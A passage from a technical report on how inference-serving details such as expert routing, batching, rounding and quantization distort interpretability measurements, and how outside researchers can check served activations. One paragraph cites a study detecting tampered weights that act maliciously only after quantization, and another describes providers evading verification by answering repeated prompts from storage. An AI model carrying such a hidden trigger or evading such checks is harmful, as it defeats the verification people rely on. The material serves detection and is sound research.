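Current open-source engines don't seem to drop tokens in ordinary use. *Capacity-Aware Inference* presents the capacity limit as an addition to conventional inference. Xin and colleagues' batch tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang both passed, also provide indirect evidence. If an expert had dropped some tokens in one batch but not in another, the results would probably have differed. But those tests don't cover every load or setting, and an outside user can't tell from a closed provider's model name whether its servers limit capacity.

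### Recording routes with activations

A researcher who saves activations from an MoE model should also save the chosen experts for each token and layer, which takes little storage. Qwen3-30B-A3B chooses 8 experts in each of its 48 layers, and one byte is enough to identify each expert, so the choices take 384 bytes per token. A single layer's residual stream vector has 2,048 coordinates and takes 4,096 bytes in bf16, more than ten times as much. Saving the gap between the k-th and (k+1)-th highest router scores would also show which choices were close.

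The engines can already supply most of this. According to *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes another training system, SGLang can return the chosen experts alongside the generated tokens. Routing data has the same labelling problems as activations. Under prefix caching, for example, the model makes no new choices for reused tokens, so Ma's team proposes storing the routes with the cached keys and values. If the engine drops tokens, the record also has to show which of the chosen experts ran.

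With the routes saved, the researcher can compare served and reference activations separately for tokens with equal and unequal routes. A median over all tokens could hide a small group with much larger differences. A token's activation after layer 18 depends on its own routes in layers 1 to 18 and, through attention, on earlier tokens' routes in layers 1 to 17, so the comparison has to include all of these routes. At the 10% rate that Ma's team found, and assuming independence across layers, only about 15% of tokens would have the same routes in all 18 layers, and almost no long prompt would match at every token. Replay is then more practical, because the reference run uses the served routes for every token, leaving only the smaller differences from rounding and gate weights.

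To find out what the deployed model computed for one request, the researcher should replay that request's expert routes in the reference run. To test whether a finding holds regardless of the engine, the researcher should instead recompute the routes in the reference run, because replay would hide part of the variation the test is meant to cover.

For a probe with weights w, a swap changes the score by w · g(E_b(x) − E_a(x)), plus any effect through later layers. This change can be small. If each expert's output is a tenth as long as the residual stream, the gate weight is 5% and the two outputs are unrelated, the swap moves the activation by 0.05 × √2 × 10%, or about 0.7% of its length. That is similar to the batch noise Khatri measured in dense models. Several swaps, or experts with longer outputs, could move it much further. None of the routing studies described here trained a probe, so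 they can't show whether a probe's verdicts flip more often when routes change. Repeating Khatri's test on an MoE model, first saving the routes and then replaying them, would measure this directly.

SAE features may be more vulnerable to routing changes than a probe that combines many signals. A feature that depends mainly on one expert's output could weaken or vanish when the router drops that expert, even if the token and its context are the same. The experts most often swapped have low gate weights, so the features they contribute to may also be weak, and Duan found that weak features were the first to degrade under quantization. Researchers who read activations inside an expert also have no data for tokens on which that expert didn't run. Storing a zero for those tokens would wrongly indicate that the expert ran and its activation was zero.

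In a patching experiment, the inserted activation can change which experts the routers choose in later layers. This change is part of the patch's effect, but rounding differences unrelated to the patch can also change the choice. Saved routes show where the patched and unpatched runs differ, but not whether the patch or rounding caused the difference. Repeating the unpatched run under other batch conditions shows which routes change without any patch. The researcher can also force the patched run to use the unpatched run's routes, but this measures a narrower effect because the patch can no longer act through the choice of experts.

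## Reproducing activation patching and circuit discovery

Rounding errors too small to change a probe's classification can still spoil an activation patching experiment, because patching measures differences between the outputs of separate runs, and many of these differences are small. If two readings of about 1 are each accurate to within 3%, a difference of 0.2 between them may be off by 30%.

### From three passes to one number

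*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu et al., 2026) breaks activation patching down into three forward passes. A common test prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a gift to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The clean run processes this prompt and saves the activations. The corrupted run processes a changed prompt, for example one in which Mary gives the gift, so that the right answer becomes "John". The patched run processes the corrupted prompt again, but replaces one component's activation with the one saved from the clean run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists causal tracing and interchange intervention among the technique's other names.

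After each pass, the researcher subtracts John's logit from Mary's. The normalized effect of the patch is

effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

which is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it fully restores the clean answer. Suppose the logit difference is about 3.0 in the clean run, −1.0 in the corrupted run and −0.8 in the patched run. The effect is then 0.2/4.0, or 0.05. A single attention head in a large model may well have an effect of this size.

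Now suppose the engine returns logits in bf16 and they lie between 8 and 16, where neighbouring values are 0.0625 apart. Rounding can shift each logit by up to 0.031, and each difference between two logits by up to 0.0625. The numerator should be about 0.2 but can range from 0.075 to 0.325, which puts the effect between about 0.02 and 0.08. The errors usually partly cancel. If the four logits in the numerator have independent rounding errors, the standard deviation of the effect is about 0.009, or nearly a fifth of its value. For logits between 16 and 32, the errors double, and the measured effect could be slightly negative.

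### When the logits share a large offset

Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change a model's predictions, but it can make rounding much coarser. *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* (Salishev, Volkovich and Granichin, October 2026) reports an extreme case in Pythia-70M. On encyclopedia text, the model's median logit was 1,061, but the median gap between its top two tokens was only 0.73. At that size, neighbouring bf16 values are 8 apart. Logits of 1,061.0 and 1,060.3 both round to 1,064 and appear tied, while logits of 1,060.3 and 1,059.6 round to 1,064 and 1,056, which turns a gap of 0.7 into 8.

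The model therefore loses the ranking of its most likely tokens. Its average loss rose from 4.55 in fp32 to 6.68 in bf16, making its perplexity about eight times as high. When Salishev and colleagues rounded only the weights to bf16 and did the arithmetic in fp32, the loss was 4.56, so rounding the weights lost almost no information. They attribute 1.7 of the 2.1 points of added loss to the last matrix multiplication, which produces the logits, and the rest to attention. This probably also explains why Vera Zúñiga found that switching to bf16 changed 80% of the top-token readings on a Pythia model of this size.

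A patching experiment that used these bf16 logits would be useless, since every logit difference would be a multiple of 8. Converting the logits to fp32 afterwards doesn't recover the lost digits. A researcher who can read the final normalized residual stream and has the model's weights can avoid the last rounding by computing the logits in fp32. A logit difference requires only two rows of the output matrix, one for "Mary" and one for "John". The activations would still contain rounding errors from earlier layers, but most of the error in this example would disappear.

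### Finding the noise floor

The simplest precaution is to run all three passes with the same batch shape, number format and code path. The patched and corrupted runs then do identical arithmetic up to the patched layer, so their activations match bit for bit before the patch and any later difference is due to it. If the batch shape changes between the two runs, their activations may differ before the patched layer. The clean and corrupted prompts should also have the same number of tokens, and prefix caching should be off, for the reasons given earlier.

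The researcher can check the patching code by replacing an activation in the corrupted run with itself. In a fixed configuration, the effect should be exactly zero. Any other value means something in the procedure changes the computation, such as a conversion between number formats or a switch to a different kernel. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which investigates why telling a model not to use a word can backfire, includes a similar check, in which the patching code patches nothing and exactly reproduces the unpatched probability.

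An exact zero doesn't show that the researcher has the right tensor, because copying the wrong tensor onto itself also changes nothing. A complementary test replaces the corrupted run's residual stream after one layer, at every token, with the clean run's values. The later layers then receive only clean values, so the effect should be 1. If the tool captures only the MLP block's contribution, the effect will differ from 1. The test won't catch a wrong layer number if the tool uses the same one for both reading and writing.

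The researcher finds the noise floor by repeating the self-patch and the corrupted run while other requests join or leave the batch. The patch has no real effect, so the spread of the results comes from the serving configuration alone. If the results have a standard deviation of 0.01, a single measured effect of 0.05 is probably real, but one of 0.015 could easily be noise. The floor may be higher in a mixture-of-experts model, because some pairs of runs will also send tokens to different experts.

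*Factorized Context Attention* (2026), which presents a method for reading long documents in blocks, also measures how much batch shape alone can change a model's scores. Qwen3-4B, running in bf16, answered 225 multiple-choice questions about novels with its sequences processed either one at a time or in batches of eight. Switching between the two changed an answer option's score by a median of 0.25 and a maximum of 1.75. Five or six answers changed, depending on how the method read them out. In a check on 11 questions, repeating the same batch shape changed nothing.

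A shift of 0.25 is larger than the whole numerator in the Mary and John example. That figure may overstate the problem for patching, because two options' scores can move together, in which case their difference changes less. The batches also contained padded sequences of different lengths, whereas patching prompts are usually short and equal in length. Still, comparing a patched run from one batch shape with a corrupted run from another could produce a spurious effect.

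On a busy server, the researcher can't keep the batch the same between runs. If the engine can patch one request without changing the others in the batch, the researcher can send the corrupted and patched versions together, and they will probably run in the same forward pass with the same kernel settings. Otherwise, the researcher needs a deterministic mode or enough repetitions to average out the noise.

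### When averaging over prompts helps

Researchers usually average a patch's effect over many prompts. For prompt i, the measured effect is

measuredᵢ = trueᵢ + biasᵢ + noiseᵢ

where the noise comes from rounding and the bias from a fixed change to the model, such as quantized weights. If the noise has standard deviation σ and is independent between prompts, its contribution to the average over n prompts has standard deviation σ/√n. With the figure of 0.009 from the example, 100 prompts reduce the noise to 0.0009, which is small compared with an effect of 0.05. The same applies to averaging over batch conditions. Khatri's finding that batch noise has no consistent drift supports treating each condition as a fresh draw.

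Averaging over prompts can recover effects smaller than a rounding step. Suppose a patch raises one logit by 0.01 and the rounding step is 0.0625. On most prompts the returned logit won't change, but on about 16% it will cross a rounding boundary and rise by a whole step. The average rise is 0.16 × 0.0625, or 0.01. This works because the logits of different prompts lie at different points between rounded values.

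Prompts on which the clean and corrupted runs barely differ can distort the average normalized effect, because that difference is the denominator. If it is only 0.25, an error of 0.0625 in the numerator changes the normalized effect by 0.25. Averaging the numerators and denominators separately and then dividing is safer because it gives such prompts little weight.

Taking absolute values before averaging also causes a problem, because positive and negative errors can no longer cancel. For a component with no effect, noise with a standard deviation of 0.036 in the logit difference produces an average absolute change of about 0.029, however many prompts the researcher uses. The circuit search described below uses a criterion of this kind.

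Averaging over more prompts reduces the quantization error that varies in sign from prompt to prompt, but not the consistent bias. Suppose a head's average effect is 0.05 in the original model and 0.03 in a 4-bit copy. Running ten thousand prompts on the 4-bit server will give a very precise estimate of 0.03, which is correct for the served model but wrong for the original. As with steering vectors, subtracting the unpatched run from the patched run cancels only the error common to both, and the patch changes the inputs to every later layer, so the errors there can differ between runs.

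Quantizing activations can also delete signals. In *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026) studied 4-bit rounding in which the step size for a whole vector is a seventh of its largest coordinate. If that coordinate is 14 times the vector's root mean square, the step is twice the root mean square, and any coordinate smaller than the root mean square becomes zero. They measured ratios of largest coordinate to root mean square between 7 and 47 in the inputs to unmodified layers. A patch that only changes such small coordinates does not affect the layer's output, and the crossing of rounding boundaries that helps with logits may never happen.

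The models kept far more of their ability to retrieve information from their context under random noise than under actual rounding error of the same size. Many quantization methods first rotate the vector, which spreads large coordinates over many smaller ones. Sathyanarayanan and Xu found that the error acts much more like noise after a full rotation, so averaging may help more in patching experiments on rotated models.

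### Circuit discovery at 8 bits

A circuit is a small part of a model's network of components that can reproduce a particular behaviour by itself. Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC) looks for one by testing the connections, or edges, between attention heads and MLP blocks. For each edge, ACDC replaces the activation passing along it with one from a corrupted prompt and measures how much the output changes. If the average absolute change is below a threshold, ACDC permanently removes the edge. GPT-2 small has about 35,000 edges, so the search requires many patched runs.

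To reduce the computing resources this takes, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PAHQ*, tried running everything in an 8-bit floating-point format instead of 32 bits, but the search stopped working. They explain that differences below about 0.016 can round to zero, while the thresholds in their tests start at 0.001. (The format can represent some smaller values, but with fewer significant digits.) An edge with a recorded effect of zero falls below every threshold, so ACDC's rule cuts it even if it matters.

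The other reason is that small contributions can be lost to rounding when they are added to larger values. This can also happen in bf16, but far less often. Between 8 and 16, the format's values are 1 apart, so if a coordinate of the residual stream is 8 and a head adds 0.4, the result rounds to 8. If a patch changes the head's contribution to 0.1, the result is still 8, and the patch appears to have no effect.

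Their remedy, PAHQ, keeps the head under examination in fp32 and runs the other heads in 8 bits. The choice of fp32 head is updated as the search moves from edge to edge. They compared the resulting circuits with known reference circuits on several tasks, including the gift sentences, completing the documentation of a Python function, and comparing numbers. An AUC of 1 means the search perfectly separates the reference circuit's edges from the others, and 0.5 is chance. Faithfulness measures how well the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour.

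| Version of ACDC | AUC, gift sentences | AUC, documentation | Faithfulness, gift sentences | Faithfulness, documentation | Faithfulness, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 8 bits throughout | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| PAHQ | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

On GPT-2, PAHQ also cut the search time from 99 minutes to 21 and the memory from 6.2 to 4.2 GB.

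PAHQ also runs everything outside the attention blocks in bf16 and combines the heads' results in fp32, so the comparison doesn't isolate the precision of the examined head. Some of the improvement probably comes from these changes, which keep small contributions from being lost in sums. In another test, Wang and colleagues varied the precision of the heads not being examined. The AUC on the gift sentences was 0.96 at 16 bits, 0.93 at 8 bits and 0.61 at 4 bits. A precise activation is therefore not enough, because its effect can be lost in later layers before it reaches the logits.

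An 8-bit production server is normally more precise than PAHQ's failed baseline. Servers that round activations for matrix multiplication usually still add the results to a 16-bit residual stream, so a contribution of 0.4 to a coordinate of 8 would not disappear. The baseline is therefore a poor estimate of how often circuits change on a real server, but it shows that a number format can be adequate for generating text and still hide the small differences a circuit search depends on. Outside researchers normally can't raise the precision of a single head on a shared server, so they would need a private copy of the model.

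### Known variation and a missing test

No published study appears to have run the same patching, attribution or circuit-discovery experiment on two inference engines, or at two batch sizes, and compared the results. There is also little direct evidence on the effect of precision. PAHQ's main tests used GPT-2 and two smaller models, and compared 32-bit precision with formats much coarser than bf16. In the closest test on newer models, Sathyanarayanan and Xu used patching in three models to trace how 4-bit activation rounding harms retrieval. The damage passed through a few dozen attention heads, and no single head accounted for it. Noise of the same size passed through the same heads, and keeping those heads at 8 bits didn't repair the damage. The study didn't test whether a circuit found in the original model would be found again in the quantized one.

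By contrast, there is plenty of evidence that circuits change for reasons unrelated to serving, such as how the researcher corrupts the prompt. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compares adding random noise to the input with replacing some of its tokens. Patching the MLP blocks of GPT-2 XL on factual prompts produced a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely visible with replaced tokens. Across the settings tested, the peak was two to five times as high with noise.

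The circuit that researchers find also depends on their choice of prompts. EAP-IG, a popular method, estimates the effects of edges from gradients instead of patching each one. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that EAP-IG finds significantly different circuits when researchers resample prompts from the same distribution, and that different sentence templates activate different circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) finds that a component's importance varies from prompt to prompt even when researchers measure it exactly. Averaging over a limited sample and then applying a cutoff can turn these small variations into different circuits.

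Using gradients to estimate the effects of patching introduces further errors. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) ranks attention heads by their estimated effects and by the effects measured with actual patching. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.35 for one model and task and 0.72 for another. One GPT-2 head ranked seventh by measured effect but 27th by estimated effect, because the estimate was less than a quarter of the measured value. If two teams find different circuits, a difference in method may therefore be the cause, even if they also used different servers.

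Rounding could plausibly add to this variation in the same way as sampling does. An edge near ACDC's threshold may fall on either side of it, and because ACDC removes edges one at a time, an early difference changes the network in which it tests all later edges. The share of edges affected is unknown, but if noise could change the decision on 1% of GPT-2's edges, about 350 decisions would be uncertain, before counting the effects on later edges.

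However, circuits with different edges may still implement the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five Pythia models, using common and rare tokens and repeating each extraction three times. The circuits differed in structure even between repetitions, but they worked about equally well on tokens of any frequency. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by the circuits for most token groups recovered at least 99% of a circuit's performance. The way researchers test a circuit can hide such differences. Keeping all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, instead of only the selected edges, raised its apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

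A direct test of serving effects would change only the engine, batch or number format, keep the prompts, corruption method and threshold fixed, and compare the resulting variation with that from drawing new prompts. *CIRCUS* (2026) offers a suitable way to record the results. It runs circuit discovery under many analysis settings and counts how often each edge appears, to separate a stable core from edges that depend on the settings. Adding serving configurations to those settings would show which edges depend on the server. Running each circuit on the same new prompts would show whether the difference affects what the circuit does.

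## How an outside researcher can check returned activations

How thoroughly an outside researcher can check returned activations depends mainly on whether the model's weights are public. If they are, the researcher can run the same tokens through their own copy of the model and compare the activations. With a closed model, they have to repeat requests, check whether the server's outputs are consistent with one another, and rely on the provider's statements.

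### Rerunning a request with open weights

The researcher needs the token IDs the server processed, including any system prompt. They run the same tokens through a reference implementation and compute the relative distance between the returned and reference activations at each token. Saving the reference activations from neighbouring layers helps test the layer label. If the vector labelled layer 18 is 1% away from the reference's layer 18 and 20% away from layers 17 and 19, the label is probably right. If layer 19 fits best, the two programs number their layers differently. If no layer fits, the server may have returned only part of the residual stream or the activation for a different token.

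A distance of 2% is harder to interpret, because it could be ordinary rounding or a KV cache that the operator has quantized without saying so. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, propose finding the limit by measuring how much honest servers differ. Their Activation-DiFR method works as follows:

1. The provider and the researcher use a shared random seed to generate the same k orthogonal directions, where k is much smaller than the number of coordinates D.
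2. The provider projects its activation a onto these directions and sends only the k resulting numbers, f = Pa, where the rows of the matrix P are the directions.
3. The researcher runs the same text through a trusted copy, obtains the activation â, and computes f̂ = Pâ.
4. The score is the distance ‖f − f̂‖, averaged over a batch of tokens.
5. The researcher computes the same score for honest runs on other GPUs and configurations, and flags the provider only if its score is higher than nearly all of these.

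Projecting activations with D coordinates onto k random directions multiplies the distances between them by about √(k/D). With 8 directions and 4,096 coordinates, the projected distance is typically 4.4% of the full one. Rounding noise and quantization error shrink by about the same factor, so an error eight times as large as the noise is still about eight times as large after projection. The projection saves bandwidth, so a researcher who already has the full activations can skip it and compare the vectors directly, but still has to set the threshold from honest runs.

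Karvonen's team tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The reference setup was vLLM in bf16 on one NVIDIA H200. The alternatives that an honest provider might run used A100 GPUs, split each layer across four GPUs, or ran Hugging Face Transformers. The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the noisiest of the three models, and includes Token-DiFR, a variant that uses only the generated tokens. The strict AUC covers only thresholds with a false alarm rate below 1%. In every column, 0.5 is chance level.

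| Method | Tokens | 4-bit weights: AUC | Strict AUC | FP8 cache: AUC | Strict AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation-DiFR | 1 | 0.991 | 0.666 | 0.921 | 0.512 |
| Activation-DiFR | 2 | 0.9997 | 0.985 | 0.951 | 0.571 |
| Activation-DiFR | 4 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.700 |
| Activation-DiFR | 16 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Token-DiFR | 300 | 0.9993 | 0.977 | 0.922 | 0.587 |
| Token-DiFR | 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.718 |
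| Token-DiFR | 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Activation-DiFR detects 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 from two output tokens. The strict AUC is a better guide than the ordinary AUC, which seems to include a hardware effect. Activation-DiFR had an ordinary AUC of about 0.85 for detecting a wrong random seed, even though the seed affects the choice of tokens but not the activations computed for a given text. The wrong-seed runs all used one type of GPU while the honest runs used several, so the classifier was probably detecting the GPU type. The strict AUC for the wrong seed was at chance, as expected.

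Small faults are easier to find when the researcher uses the same type of GPU as the provider. Detecting an FP8 cache on the same model with an AUC of 0.999 required the provider to send 0.28 bytes of fingerprint per token when both sides used H200s, and 7.25 bytes when the provider used an A100.

The choice of reference software matters even more for interpretability, because researchers usually make their reference runs in Transformers. For the dense models, every honest configuration matched the reference token about 99% of the time. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an honest Transformers run matched only 95% of tokens, less than a vLLM run with an FP8 cache (96%). Karvonen's team therefore left Transformers out of the honest set in its main results for this model. The differences in expert routing between engines described earlier are a likely cause of the lower agreement. A researcher with a mixture-of-experts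 model should first compare the served run with a reference run on the same engine, then measure the gap to Transformers separately.

A match shows that the claimed model would compute these activations from this text, but not that it wrote the text. A provider could generate an answer with a cheaper model and then run it through the claimed model to get valid activations. This matters little for studying how the model reads text, but researchers studying how it produces answers also need to check that it generated the tokens.

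### Checking the tokens alone

Token-DiFR relies on the way vLLM and many other engines sample. The engine adds a random number gᵢ, multiplied by the temperature T, to each token's logit ℓᵢ and picks the token with the highest total. Anyone who knows the seed can generate the same random numbers. The researcher recomputes the totals and scores the provider's token c by

margin = maxᵢ(ℓᵢ + T gᵢ) − (ℓ_c + T g_c)

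which is zero if both sides pick the same token. Suppose the researcher's totals are 14.20 for "river" and 14.17 for "stream". If the provider returned "stream", the margin is 0.03, which rounding could easily explain. A token with a total of 9 would give a margin of 5.2, which rounding could not. Most tokens match even on a misconfigured server, so the method needs hundreds or thousands of them.

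At temperature zero, sampling uses no random numbers, so an outsider can run the test on any open-weight provider without its cooperation. In November 2025, Karvonen's team tested five public services for Llama-3.1-8B this way, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq scored between the local bf16 and FP8-cache runs, which fits the near-bf16 service it advertised. SiliconFlow scored close to the local run with FP8 weights, which it advertised using. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template with a different system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference. A high score therefore shows that a provider's setup differs from the reference, but doesn't identify the difference. A provider could also pass the test by serving the correct model only at temperature zero.

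*DiFR* did not test speculative decoding. To check a server that uses it, a researcher would need the provider to record, for each token, whether the sampler accepted a draft token, replaced a rejected one or added a bonus token.

Honest quantization can also cause false positives. *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* used Token-DiFR to look for tampered weights that behave normally at full precision but maliciously after quantization. With a full-precision reference, the test also flagged honest 4-bit deployments, because quantization alone made them differ from the reference. When the reference also ran at 4 bits, the test flagged every malicious model and no clean one. Researchers who check activations should likewise run the reference in the format the provider has declared, because otherwise rounding from that format can hide an undeclared fault.

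### Replaying the computation bit for bit

Any tolerance leaves room for small faults, which is why Thinking Machines wanted exact matches. The deterministic modes described earlier provide them but slow the server down. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) keeps the fast kernels and has the provider record enough information for someone else to repeat the additions in the same order. Cankaya works on the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, and intends the method for checking compliance with international agreements on AI.

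Cankaya repeated runs of Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM models on NVIDIA GPUs in several number formats. With the GPU model, software, weights, parallelism and batch size fixed, the results were almost always identical. The exceptions came from a kernel for some integer-quantized weights, in which GPU cores add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Qwen3-8B in GPTQ format varied from run to run with this kernel but was repeatable with another. The text of the other requests in the batch never affected the result, so the provider needs to record the batch size but not the text of those requests.

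Batch size also had no effect during prefill of sequences longer than about 4,000 tokens. This supports the earlier explanation of why some experiments found no batch effect in prefill.

Cankaya compared hidden states in Transformers, but the vLLM tests compared only log-probabilities because the version tested (0.11.2) exposed nothing else through its public interface. Matching log-probabilities can't show that an extraction tool copied the right tensor.

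To make a replay possible, the provider has to disclose:

- the GPU model
- the exact weights in their deployed format
- how it splits the model across GPUs, separately for prefill and decode
- all software versions and any custom kernels
- the batch size at every forward pass

If prefill and decode share a pass, the provider also has to record the phase and length of each sequence in it. If the engine uses prefix caching, the provider presumably needs to record which tokens came from the cache, since reuse can change the rounding. Batch-invariant kernels remove the need to record the batch size.

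A researcher with the wrong type of GPU can't replay the run directly. Cankaya found identical hidden states on an H100 and an H200, which share a chip design, but not across GPU generations. Across generations, the effects of batch size and tensor parallelism were indistinguishable from those of the hardware. Larger changes were still detectable. Switching the attention implementation moved the results 5 to 10 times as far as changing the GPU did, and using AWQ weights instead of GPTQ moved them 21 to 27 times as far.

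Cankaya's alternative is a program that imitates the GPU's rounding on a CPU. For one attention block of Qwen3-4B with 4,000 tokens, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. It also reproduced a full pass through the model for short prompts on an A100. But on an H100 with a 100-token prompt, 38% of the values after one matrix multiplication were wrong, because NVIDIA's library used a proprietary kernel that the program doesn't imitate. The program covers only dense models on NVIDIA hardware.

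Nobody has to replay every request. If a fraction p of the records is wrong and the researcher checks n at random, the chance of finding at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of the records are wrong, 300 checks will find at least one error 95% of the time. This assumes that a check never misses a wrong record, which is realistic for exact matches but less so for tests with a tolerance.

Interpretability researchers rarely need bit-exact replay to use a probe, and few providers would log everything it requires for them. Replay is most useful when two parties disagree about a borderline result from a past request.

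### Comparing the last layer with the log-probabilities

A much cheaper check needs only two published parts of the model, the final normalization and the output matrix W. If h is the returned last-layer state before normalization, the logits and log-probabilities should be

z = W · norm(h)

log p(t) = z_t − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where j runs over the vocabulary. For a model with 4,096 coordinates and 150,000 tokens, the output matrix takes about 1.2 GB in bf16, so this runs on a laptop. The researcher can avoid even the sum by comparing two tokens, because

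log p(a) − log p(b) = z_a − z_b

Suppose the server reports log-probabilities of −0.22 for "Paris" and −3.10 for "Lyon", a difference of 2.88. If the returned state gives logits of 21.42 and 18.55, the difference is 2.87, which matches to well within the rounding error of bf16 logits of that size. The state at each token predicts the next token, so the researcher has to compare it with the log-probabilities for the next token. Those log-probabilities must come from before the server applies the temperature, and the researcher must repeat any other step the model applies to its logits, such as the cap in Gemma 2.

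This check detects shifted rows, another user's activations, a normalization applied twice, and a last layer that lacks part of the residual stream. It can't detect a vector scaled to the wrong length, because the normalization in most current models removes the length. It also doesn't test whether the middle layers, where most probes and SAEs operate, are labeled correctly. It usually misses quantized weights, because the state and the log-probabilities come from the same quantized computation.

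In principle, a version of the check works without the weights. For a model with the usual normalization and no cap on its logits, the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals v · h/‖h‖, where v is a fixed unknown vector. A researcher with more than 4,096 positions at which the server reported both log-probabilities could estimate v from most of them and predict the difference at the rest. Accurate predictions would show that the states and log-probabilities come from the same model, though not which model. This requires a provider that returns log-probabilities. According to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI returned the top 20 in March 2025 and Anthropic returned none.

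### What repeated requests show about a closed model

To measure how much the activations vary with server load, a researcher can send the same set of prompts at different times of day and report the spread of the relative distances. Repeating the set throughout a project also shows whether the provider changed something, because all the activations would shift at once.

Repeating a prompt can expose a substitution that happens only sometimes, but not a constant error, such as a wrong layer or an undeclared 4-bit copy. If a provider sends 10% of requests to a quantized copy, 20 repeats have an 88% chance of reaching that copy at least once. A 4-bit copy's activations should stand out clearly from batch noise.

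Output text gives much weaker evidence. When Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the outputs of quantized models from those of the originals, accuracy stayed between 48% and 52%. They also ran a statistical test on whole answers from two 70-billion-parameter models. When 20% of the answers came from an 8-bit copy, the test flagged a substitution no more often than it would have if there had been none.

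Newer text-based tests are stronger but narrower in scope. *KBF* (2026) compared a reseller's service with the developer's official one and detected all 155 substitutions it tried without rejecting any of 16 honest controls. This method cannot check the official service itself. *AgentProv* (2026) found that a provider's own system prompt can make such tests falsely flag an honest provider for substitution. Even a perfect test of model identity would not show which layer a returned vector came from.

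A dishonest provider could recognize repeated prompts and answer them from storage, or send only those prompts to the model it advertises. Cai and colleagues describe this evasion for benchmark questions. A researcher can make it harder by sending prompts that begin with the same passage and end differently. If each token in the model attends only to itself and earlier tokens, the activations for the shared passage should match apart from rounding differences. The test also reveals mislabelled rows and hidden text that changes between requests, such as a date in the system prompt, but it doesn't detect a hidden prompt that stays the same.

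### Third parties and attested hardware

Only someone with access to the weights can close the remaining gap. Most directly, an evaluator inside the company could make a reference run and publish the distances between its activations and the returned ones, without publishing the weights. Goodfire's planned place inside OpenAI could allow this, though such checks don't appear in any public account of the agreement. The evaluator could also confirm layer labels and number formats, which no outside test can do.

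Cai and colleagues suggest trusted execution environments, protected processor modes in which the operator can't alter a running program unnoticed. The hardware signs a statement that identifies the software and weights it has loaded. This would rule out a secret substitution of the model if a trusted party had linked the identifier to the declared model. The statement would show that the activations came from the right layer only if it covered the extraction code and somebody had reviewed that code. Cankaya's program matched an H100 in the same cases in confidential mode as in normal mode, so the protection needn't add numerical differences.

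Cryptographic proofs could in theory replace this trust in hardware, because they let a provider prove that it ran a computation without revealing the weights. But they are far too slow for now. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs 986 seconds of preparation and 803 seconds of proving for one forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model.

### What a paper should report

Readers can judge a result from served activations only if they know how the server computed those activations, because those details help them find or rule out particular failures.

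| Detail | Failure it helps to find |
|---|---|
| Engine, extraction tool, their versions and the layer numbering | Wrong layer, missing residual or normalization |
| GPU model, GPUs per layer | Rounding differences between machines, partial sums |
| Weight format and quantization method | Damaged features, shifted probe thresholds |
| Activation format | Overflow, rounding that depends on other requests |
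| KV cache format | Errors that enter through attention to earlier tokens |
| Batching mode, chunked prefill, prefix caching | Noise that varies with load, missing rows, leftover steering |
| Speculative decoding | Activations of rejected tokens in the data |
| Chosen experts per token and layer | Jumps caused by a change of expert |
| Token IDs, with template and system prompt | Shifted labels, hidden text |

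The software version should include the GPU libraries. Cankaya found that moving from CUDA 11.8 to 12.1 changed Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states by 1–5%, while moving from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing. The 1–5% change is at least as large as the effect of batch size in Khatri's tests.

An activation format can matter more than its bit width suggests. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. In fp32, changing the batch size changed a coordinate of that vector by at most about 0.0000001. In an 8-bit format that sets its scale from the whole batch, the other inputs in the batch changed a coordinate by up to 0.03.

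Researchers should report batching settings in their papers even when the settings seem to affect only speed. In *Attention to Detail*, Zine, Coignion and colleagues (2026) ran five models in vLLM with three attention kernels and with prefix caching and chunked prefill on or off. They found that these options can also affect accuracy.

A paper should also report the measured distance from a reference run or, if no reference exists, the spread over repeated requests. Patching studies should include the result of patching an activation with itself. Closed providers may refuse to disclose many details of their inference stacks. The paper should then list those details as unknown and give the dates of its requests, so readers can connect the results with any change the provider announces later.
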